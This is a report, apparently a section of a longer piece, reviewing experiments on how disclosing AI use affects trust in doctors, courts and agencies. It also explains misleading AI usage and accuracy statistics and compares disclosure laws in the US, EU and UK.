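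*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In each experiment, people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives the size of three of these drops: students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

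The studies of judges left open whether people object to AI itself or to professionals handing over their work, and the grading experiment provides some evidence on this. According to a summary of the paper on a teaching blog (Glessmer, 2025), some students read that the teacher had used AI, others that a teaching assistant had helped, and others nothing about help. Students trusted the teacher less in the AI version than in the other two. Handing over work therefore doesn't explain the whole drop, at least in teaching.

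A 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, gives more detail on one such experiment. Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted the letter, and the other half saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group, 15% (0.46 standard deviations) lower than the 2.81 in the second. With so few people, the true drop could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.82 points. People may also expect particular care over a dismissal letter, so the result may not apply to a benefit office that uses AI to sort its post.

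Schilke and Reimann think that AI use first strikes people as unusual for the job, which leads them to see the director as less committed and less authentic. They acknowledge that this order is unproven, because they measured these impressions but didn't vary them separately. If they are right, the drop should shrink as AI becomes routine. One result from the earlier experiments is slightly at odds with this idea. *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, which they wrote for the Mexican business school EGADE, reports that people who liked technology or thought AI accurate reacted less strongly, but people who often used AI themselves did not. However, someone may use a chatbot every day and still find it odd for a professor to grade with one.

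Patients reacted much more mildly in an experiment at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of its patient panel in late 2023. Participants read replies to three hypothetical messages to a doctor, about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as the doctor's or AI's, or left it unlabelled, regardless of who had written it, so some labels were false.

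Patients were satisfied with 78% of the replies that had an AI label and 81% of those with no label. On a five-point scale, the AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points relative to no label (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.17). Patients rated replies written by AI 0.30 points higher than those written by physicians, whatever the label. Since the two effects didn't noticeably interact, a truthfully labelled AI reply would score about 0.21 points higher than a physician's reply with no label. The label's effect did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the message.

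The Duke patients could read the reply and judge it, while many participants in the Arizona experiments had to judge a stranger from a short description. That may be why the label mattered less at Duke, though the Duke team also asked about satisfaction and the Arizona team about trust.

### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

At Duke, patients were about as satisfied with unlabelled replies as with replies that carried a doctor's name. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assumed a person had written the replies unless told otherwise. The University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use* describes research by Zhu and Molnar on how people judge everyday messages when AI use is secret or uncertain, and its title suggests that people make the same assumption there.

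If people assume that a human did the work unless told otherwise, an institution that uses AI without saying so leaves most of them with a false belief. In that case, few people in these experiments' comparison groups suspected AI, so the measured drops are probably close to the full effect of believing that AI was involved. This may be less true now that many patients are unsure whether their providers use AI, since they may interpret silence differently.

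### Being found out

The closest test of a public institution compares disclosing AI use up front with having it exposed later. In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 US adults four social media messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The messages covered melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. One group saw no mention of AI, another saw a denial that AI was involved, a third saw the label "edited by AI" and a fourth saw "generated by AI". A fifth group read the messages without a label and was then told that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for messages like these and had decided not to say so. As far as the researchers knew, AI had played no part in any of the messages, so only the claims about it varied.

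Early disclosure lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, from a high starting level. Denying AI use had no significant advantage over not mentioning it.

Long and colleagues report that disclosing AI use lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, and that late disclosure lowered it by 0.50 points more than early disclosure did. The 0.18 appears to be an average across everyone who heard about AI, early or late. If the two early groups and the one late group were the same size, early disclosure lowered trustworthiness by only about 0.01 points and late disclosure by about 0.51, because (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.51) ÷ 3 is roughly 0.18. This would explain why they conclude that early disclosure damaged the message but not its source.

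People also learned slightly less from messages with an AI label. Long and colleagues found that the label reduced the odds of a correct answer by 17%. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly, so the reduction amounts to roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight. That loss still matters for an agency that wants people to recognise melanoma.

On these figures, staying silent about AI use protects the message, but it protects the agency's reputation only if discovery is very unlikely. Ober likewise quotes Schilke as saying that exposure by a third party was the worst outcome for trust. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025), an experiment with 997 people, found that an AI byline at the top of an article did not significantly reduce its credibility, but that later revealing hidden AI use made both the article and its source less credible.

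The late disclosure in the CDC experiment combined AI use with a deliberate decision to hide it, so people might have reacted as badly to news that the agency had secretly paid an advertising firm to write its messages. The experiment also does not show how people would react if the CDC had not thought to mention AI and later announced it without prompting, the position many hospitals are in.

Lower ratings didn't always change what people did. The CDC labels had no significant effect on how often people clicked for more information, though few clicked at all. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author. The AI label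 didn't make the argument less persuasive, as measured by the change in people's support for the policy.

### Explaining a decision

An institution can also explain what the software did. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) separates access, meaning outsiders can examine the algorithm, from explanation, meaning people can understand how it reached a decision. It used two scenarios, a visa refusal, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and part of the gain extended to the human official, but the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios.

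Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, repeated the experiment in China and confirmed that explanations raise trust. Access to the algorithm also mattered, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. A public register of algorithms mostly provides access, so the original evidence suggests it would do less than a letter giving reasons to raise the trust of someone whose claim had failed.

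Explanations may raise trust even if they contain little information. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* that any form of explanation for a police system's recommendations strengthened people's trust and their trust-related behaviour. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort of explaining rather than to the content of the explanation.

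If so, a vague or even wrong explanation could work as well as an accurate one, so trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A better measure is whether people understand the decision well enough to judge it. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, used "correct judgement" as an outcome when testing ways to explain AI's role in credit decisions. In a trial run, baseline judgements were already 87.5% correct, so even a very good explanation would have had little room to improve them.

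### Promising safeguards

Statements about safeguards seem to affect trust less than explanations do. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, reports two experiments in Belgium. All participants read about three federal AI projects, which would detect road damage, select tax returns for fraud checks and track crowds at events through mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had concerns about privacy, data security and decisions that are hard to explain.

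Randomly chosen groups then read further assurances. In the first experiment, these covered supervision by independent lawyers, fully explainable decisions and limits on the data used. In the second, they covered officials who would evaluate every AI output before a final decision, checks for discrimination, and secure storage. Hardly any of the assurances affected trust. Those on discrimination and security may have increased it slightly, but the effect wasn't robust.

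People's existing attitudes predicted their trust much better than what they read did. Those who worried about privacy or had experienced discrimination trusted the projects less, whatever they read. One respondent recalled losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date between them and their mother. Someone with that experience has little reason to believe the same government when it promises to be careful with the next system.

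The Belgian experiments don't show that safeguards are useless. A legal check can prevent a scandal even if it doesn't impress people who read about it. Every group had also just read about the experts' concerns, and a paragraph of promises may not have been enough to outweigh them.

Other evidence suggests that promising human control can help. Naomi Aoki stresses the importance of assuring the public that "humans are still in the decision loop" for trust in AI in the title of an online experiment announced in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*. A similar promise in the Belgian statement about officials had little effect, so the assurance doesn't work everywhere. People's trust in the officials concerned may matter as much as the wording.

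### Labels that mislead

A label that says only that AI was used can be accurate and still mislead people. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, an AI label lowered headlines' accuracy ratings and people's willingness to share them by 2.66 percentage points, while a "false" label lowered them by 9.33. The AI label had this effect even when headlines were true or written by people.

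In the second experiment, some participants also read a definition of the label. The penalty disappeared whether the definition said that AI had only improved the style or had written a first draft. It remained when the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and when there was no definition. People who see only "AI-generated" therefore seem to assume that AI did everything. A patient who reads that AI generated the notes of an appointment may likewise not realise that the doctor corrected them.

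Shorter qualifications haven't worked as well. In the CDC experiment, "edited by AI" was no better than "generated by AI". Schilke and Reimann told participants that the person had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output, and trust still fell. The conflict with Altay and Gilardi's result may come from what each study measured. Altay and Gilardi's participants judged whether a headline was accurate, while Schilke and Reimann's judged whether to trust a person. Learning that AI only polished a text may settle doubts about its accuracy but not about whether its author did the work, and litigants probably care about both.

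More detail can also lower trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, only a detailed disclosure reduced trust, but both detailed and one-line disclosures led people to check sources more. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the extra checking is arguably what a disclosure should achieve. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews newer studies and notes that focus groups want more than a bare label when AI use is substantive. It also notes that this evidence on disclosure comes from American, Dutch and British samples.

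AI labels can make people worse at telling true from false. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made people find correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible.

### Correcting beliefs about how common AI is

None of these experiments told people how many hospitals, judges or agencies use AI and then measured their beliefs, trust and behaviour. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment came closest, but it corrected a mistaken idea of how much AI had done, not of how often anyone uses it. Kuklinski and colleagues' work on welfare suggests that people who are confidently wrong are the hardest to correct.

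Correcting a mistaken belief about AI use could raise or lower trust, depending on the mistake. Suppose that believing an institution uses AI lowers a person's rating of it by 0.5 points. If 20% of patients know that their hospital uses AI scribes and a letter raises this to 90%, the hospital's average rating falls by 0.35 points. If 60% of a court's users wrongly think that it uses AI to write rulings and a statement cuts this to 20%, the court's average rating rises by 0.2 points. The hospital could also add that most hospitals use scribes. If Schilke and Reimann are right about unusual behaviour, this might make the scribe seem normal and shrink the drop in each believer's rating, say from 0.5 to 0.3 points.

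| Statement | Believe AI is used, before | Believe AI is used, after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: "We use AI scribes" | 20% | 90% | −0.35 |
| Hospital: "We use AI scribes, like most hospitals" | 20% | 90% | −0.17 |
| Court: "AI does not write our rulings" | 60% | 20% | +0.20 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why experiments on disclosure can make accuracy look more damaging than it is. Nearly all of these experiments reveal AI use people hadn't suspected, and few correct exaggerated beliefs about it.

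Polling firms have instead tested whether examples of AI's benefits raise trust. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,522 US adults in September 2026, in which the share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55% after respondents reviewed 65 real examples. These included a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that flagged more than 130,000 veterans at risk and a Johns Hopkins system credited with cutting sepsis deaths by about 20%.

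The report mentions no control group, and people who have just read 65 favourable examples can easily guess which answer the pollster expects. The lack of unfavourable examples also matters, because in the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, mentioning a risk alongside the benefits erased the gain in trust. A hospital that published only its successes might get a similar rise, but it would give patients a more favourable picture than the facts support.

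### When accuracy costs trust

The main argument for disclosing AI use, even if doing so lowers trust ratings, is that trust based on a false belief isn't worth protecting. For example, a patient may trust a message written by software because she thinks her doctor wrote it. Trust helps her only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the AI and the people using it are. Cavalier and colleagues add that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen the existing imbalance of power between patients and clinicians.

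People who favor disclosing less can reply that a bare label may replace one false belief with another. If AI drafts a letter and a doctor rewrites half of it, a patient who sees no label thinks the doctor wrote it all, and one who sees "AI-generated" is about as wrong in thinking that AI did. The label may also make patients pay less attention to good advice. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that mere disclosure means little to patients and that technical detail may overwhelm them.

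This is a good argument against bare labels but a weak one for not disclosing AI use, because Altay and Gilardi removed the penalty by defining what AI had done. An institution that worries about misleading people can also explain what AI did. But it shouldn't choose the wording simply by asking people which they like. Cavalier and colleagues had 893 patients rank five disclosure statements, and the most popular, with 33% of first choices, had the wording "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That would have poorly described the AI replies in their own experiment, which a language model wrote and physicians barely changed.

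Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose whether to hear about AI, which they call ethically reasonable but hard to do in practice. This would respect patients who don't want to know. But a patient who doesn't suspect AI is involved has no particular reason to ask, so the default would decide what most patients learn.

A fall in trust after disclosure may also be justified. Students who expected a professor to read their essays may have a fair complaint if software graded the essays instead, and an institution that treats their reaction as a communication problem would miss it. To distinguish a justified fall from prejudice, an experiment has to vary the quality of the work as well as the label. The Duke experiment came close to this, and the text of the reply affected patients' satisfaction more than the label did. Litigants usually can't judge the quality of a ruling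 as easily as patients can judge whether a message is friendly and detailed, so a label would probably have more influence in court.

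## How to describe AI use and its risks accurately

A label that says only "AI-generated" can mislead people as much as no label, because many assume that AI did all the work. An accurate statement has to describe what the AI did and what people did, which takes eight pieces of information. The table gives them for an invented court that uses AI to summarise written arguments.

| Information | The invented court's statement |
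|---|---|
| Task | AI summarises the written arguments in civil motions. |
| Stage of the decision | Staff make the summary before the hearing, while preparing the judge's file. |
| How often | We did this for 1,200 of 4,000 civil motions. |
| Who decides | The judge, who also reads the original arguments. |
| How we catch errors | A staff attorney compares every summary with the originals, and both sides receive a copy. |
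| Known error rate | We rechecked 200 of the 1,200 summaries, chosen at random. Fourteen (7%) still left out or misstated an argument. |
| What we don't use AI for | Our rules forbid staff to use AI to draft rulings or recommend outcomes. |
| Date | These figures cover January to June 2026. |

The frequency is a share of motions, not of judges, so that litigants can tell how likely AI is to touch their own case.

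"A person makes the final decision" is a weak assurance by itself. An official who accepts 995 of every 1,000 of the software's recommendations might have an excellent tool, or might have stopped checking. To find out which, an agency could have a second official decide a random sample of the cases without seeing the software's output, then publish how often the two officials disagreed.

Many institutions will not know their error rate. They should say that they haven't measured it, since readers may take silence to mean that errors are rare.

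The list of things AI isn't used for needs the most care, because a rule against using AI doesn't prove that nobody uses it. Several judges told Jaitley and colleagues that they weren't sure whether their own staff used it. The invented court's statement therefore describes its rule without promising that every clerk follows it. If ordinary software that follows fixed rules makes some of the decisions, the statement should mention that too, or it will mislead people, as a careless reading of Estonia's denial could.

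Few people will read all eight items, so the order matters. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes four weeks of online discussions, which 32 members of the British public completed. Participants most wanted to know what an algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and how to ask a question. They ranked human oversight sixth and risks seventh among ten kinds of information that should be available on request.

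The study was small and reflects what people expected to want, but it supports a short notice backed by a fuller record. The notice should probably include who decides and the most serious known risk, because a patient who has never thought about an alert's errors won't know to ask about them. The notice should also say what task the system does instead of relying on the word "algorithm", since some participants gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example of one.

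### Three true headlines from one survey

A headline often has room for only one number, but the survey of federal judges supports at least three, all true of the judges who replied.

| Headline | Judges | What a reader may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| "Most federal judges have used AI in their work" | 69 of 112 | Most judges rely on AI routinely |
| "About one in five federal judges uses AI weekly" | 25 of 112 | AI shapes about a fifth of rulings |
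| "About 2% of federal judges draft filed documents with AI" | 2 of 110 | The other 98% issue rulings that AI has not touched |

The majority of federal judges who "have used AI" depends on those who hardly use it. Of the 69 judges in that majority, 22 chose "rarely", and the other 47 are 42% of the 112 who answered. On a later question, 56 of 110 judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The answers therefore support both "Most federal judges have used AI in their work" and "Most federal judges don't use AI in their work".

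The weekly figure, which includes daily users, is a better measure of regular use, but it counts judges instead of cases and doesn't show what the judges use AI for. It also combines courts with very different rates. About 32% of the bankruptcy judges used AI at least weekly, compared with 14% of the district judges, who hear most other federal cases.

The 2% figure comes closest to measuring what worries people about AI in court, but it is based on two judges. Allowing only for sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%, or between four and about 110 of the 1,738 judges on the researchers' list. The figure also leaves out drafting by law clerks.

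Real headlines about the survey differed in a similar way. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) put the majority in its headline and the 22.4% in the text. The university's release led with "broad adoption", although the study's summary calls adoption "broad but infrequent". ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* included both points in its headline.

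Torre News' *US federal judges increasingly turn to AI* (2026) misreported a university survey of 110 judges. According to its opening line, over half of the judges were increasingly using AI to prepare for hearings and draft rulings. At most two had drafted a ruling with AI, and a survey conducted once can't show an increase. Readers of the article would greatly overestimate how many judges draft rulings with AI and think a university study supported that estimate.

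A less misleading headline would be "Most federal judges in survey have tried AI, mainly for research; 2% draft court documents with it". "Tried" includes judges who rarely use AI, "in survey" limits the claim to judges who replied, and the 2% keeps readers from assuming that AI writes most rulings. "Mainly for research" is fair because 33 of the 54 judges who named any use chose legal research.

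The headline still omits the clerks. Some readers will also take "research" to mean that AI had no influence, although a research tool that misses a precedent can affect a ruling. The opening paragraph should therefore add that the answers date from December 2025, that 78% of the judges asked didn't reply, and that the 2% doesn't include staff.

### When "90% accurate" misleads

Error rates are even easier to misreport than usage. Suppose a hospital uses software that warns staff when an inpatient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, and 200 of them develop sepsis. The software catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients.

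| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 160 patients with sepsis and 8,820 without it. That makes 8,980 of 10,000, so the hospital can truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. But only 160 of the 1,140 alerts, or 14%, are for patients who have sepsis.

A nurse who thinks "90% accurate" means that 90% of alerts are right would expect about 1,026 of the flagged patients to have sepsis, about five times the 200 cases in the whole hospital. Accuracy looks high because most patients don't have sepsis and the software usually raises no alert for them. Software that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate but would miss all 200 cases.

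The other percentages also depend on what is being counted. "Catches 80%" is a share of patients with sepsis, and "wrongly flags 10%" is a share of patients without it. Someone could easily read the 10% as a share of alerts and conclude that nine alerts in ten are real. The "90% error rate" in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth could mislead readers in the same way, because it is a share of only the denials that were appealed.

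An alert that is wrong 86% of the time can still be useful, because 14% of the patients it flags have sepsis, compared with 2% of all admitted patients. Among patients with no alert, about one in 220 has it. Whether 980 false alarms are acceptable depends partly on what staff do after an alert. A nurse's second look takes little time, but unnecessary antibiotics can harm patients.

The benefit also depends on what staff would have noticed anyway. If nurses would have spotted 120 of the 160 cases just as early without the software, it helps only 40 patients. The hospital can learn this only by comparing its results with the alert to its results from before the alert was introduced, or to those of wards that don't use it.

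The same software can also perform very differently elsewhere. In an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it would again catch 160 but wrongly flag only 80 of the other 800. Two-thirds of its alerts would then be real, even though its accuracy would fall slightly, to 88%. A hospital that copies a figure from the software company's brochure may therefore publish one that doesn't apply to its own patients.

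A short notice for patients could put all this as follows:

> Software checks every inpatient's records for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When it raises an alert, a nurse examines the patient and a doctor decides on treatment. About 14 in every 100 alerts are for patients who have sepsis. The software misses about one in five patients who have it, so staff watch for signs in everyone. These figures cover 10,000 admissions in 2025. You can ask your nurse any questions.

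AI scribes need a different measure, because a note that is mostly right can still contain a dangerous mistake. With patients' consent, a clinic could compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the appointments and report how many notes contained an error that might affect care. Counting doctors' corrections would be easier, but it would miss the errors they overlook, which are the ones that reach the patient's record.

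### What the law requires

No law discussed here requires every institution to provide all eight pieces of information, and several of these laws don't apply when a person has checked or changed what the AI produced. The public is least likely to notice AI in those cases.

The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025. Under rule 10.430, the policy must require disclosure when a work provided to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The disclosure must name the AI system and describe how the court used it, so it would be much better than a label saying only that AI was used.

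But very few documents will qualify. On a plain reading, the duty to disclose no longer applies once a clerk adds one paragraph of their own to a ten-page AI draft. The rule also doesn't cover judges' work on cases. A separate standard, 10.80, does, but it says only that judges "should consider" disclosing AI use in material for the public. Neither requires a judge to tell the parties that AI drafted the ruling.

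A litigant who has heard that California courts must disclose AI work may wrongly take an unlabelled ruling as proof that no AI was involved.

California's health law AB 3030 has a similar gap. According to the State of California's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services*, clinics and hospitals must put a disclaimer on messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information. The law firm BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that the message must also tell patients how to reach a human, and that these requirements don't apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

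The label is accurate where it appears, since nobody licensed has reviewed the text. But when a message has no label, the patient can't tell whether a doctor wrote it or approved an AI draft without changing a word. The physicians in the Duke experiment barely changed the AI replies, yet replies like those would need no label in California because a physician had reviewed them.

Texas goes further. TAFP's *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, from the state's association of family doctors, describes two laws. One requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. The other requires notice of AI use by the date of treatment, except in emergencies. This notice, required since 1 January 2026, must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language. TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, from a medical liability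 insurer, points out that the laws leave doctors to work out their own procedures.

Texas patients who wrongly think their doctor doesn't use AI should learn otherwise from the required notice. But a clinic might try to comply with a single sentence in the forms new patients sign, leaving them to guess whether AI reads their scans or types their notes. It is also less clear that the notice must cover an AI scribe, which records treatment but doesn't choose it. Healthcare Dive reports that 72% of respondents to the Pew survey want to know when AI takes notes.

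Other states regulate particular uses. According to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), Maine now requires mental health professionals to get a patient's consent before using AI to record a session. This is the most direct correction in any of these laws, because the patient hears about a specific tool just before it starts and can refuse it. From January 2027, Utah's insurers must tell enrollees whether AI reviews requests for prior authorisation. The same law requires health professionals to make any refusal using their own judgment, and adding this to the notice could reassure people who think that software alone refuses care.

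Two more of the laws that Silverboard and colleagues describe require insurers to report to regulators. Insurers in Washington must report how many requests they denied with the help of AI, and those in Maryland must report their adverse decisions each quarter and whether AI or other software played a part. Journalists should be careful with these counts. An insurer that reports 500 AI-assisted denials could have used AI on 1,000 requests or on 100,000, and the count doesn't measure how many of the denials were wrong.

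In the European Union, the main duties come from the AI Act, but those that matter most for courts and benefit offices have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products, including many medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

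The postponed rules include Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when a stand-alone high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A claimant who doesn't know that software scored their application therefore won't get a notice under the Act until the end of 2027. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions. An explanation would correct more false beliefs than the notice, but mainly for people who ask for one.

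AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the transparency duties in Article 50 mostly kept their original date of 2 August 2026. They require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which corrects one specific mistake, taking a chatbot for a person. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that companies must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Software can detect this mark, but a person reading a letter from a benefit office won't see it.

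The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) comes closest to including all eight items. Its template covers a tool's purpose, its role in the decision, human review, scale of use, performance, the appeal process and risks. The standard's example is a fictional council that uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Staff check the allocations and can overrule them, and families have two weeks to appeal. The template also covers how the organisation did the job before, which readers need to know to judge whether the tool is an improvement.

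In the UK, only central government has to publish algorithmic transparency records. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) excludes bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act. Hospitals may publish records but don't have to. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 125 published records.

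Few of the people affected are likely to read these records. Participants in the BritainThinks study expected to look for such information only if they had a problem, and the researchers concluded that signs, letters and local announcements would do more than a register. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that the government studied the records' effect on public trust in March 2026, but doesn't give the result. It describes the method as an analysis of published records, but only a study of readers could show whether the records changed anyone's beliefs.

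| Rule | What people learn | Would it correct a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| California courts, rule 10.430 | How the court used AI and which system | Rarely, because few documents are entirely AI output |
| California judges, standard 10.80 | Nothing, unless the judge chooses to tell them | No |
| California health messages, AB 3030 | That AI wrote the message, and how to reach a person | Only for messages that no licensed provider reviewed |
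| Texas health notices | That their provider uses AI | Yes about whether, but not necessarily about how |
| Maine mental health consent | That AI will record this session | Yes |
| Utah insurers, from 2027 | Whether AI reviews requests | Yes about whether, but not necessarily about how |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That a chatbot is AI | Only about the chatbot |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | That a high-risk system helps to decide their case | Yes about whether, but not necessarily about how |
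| UK transparency standard | Most of the eight items | Yes, for those who read the record |

These rules apply only where an institution uses AI, so they mainly correct underestimates of that use. None requires a court to tell people that AI doesn't write its rulings, so a court whose users believe it does will have to correct them voluntarily. It could print one sentence on the letter that announces a hearing date and say where to find a fuller record.
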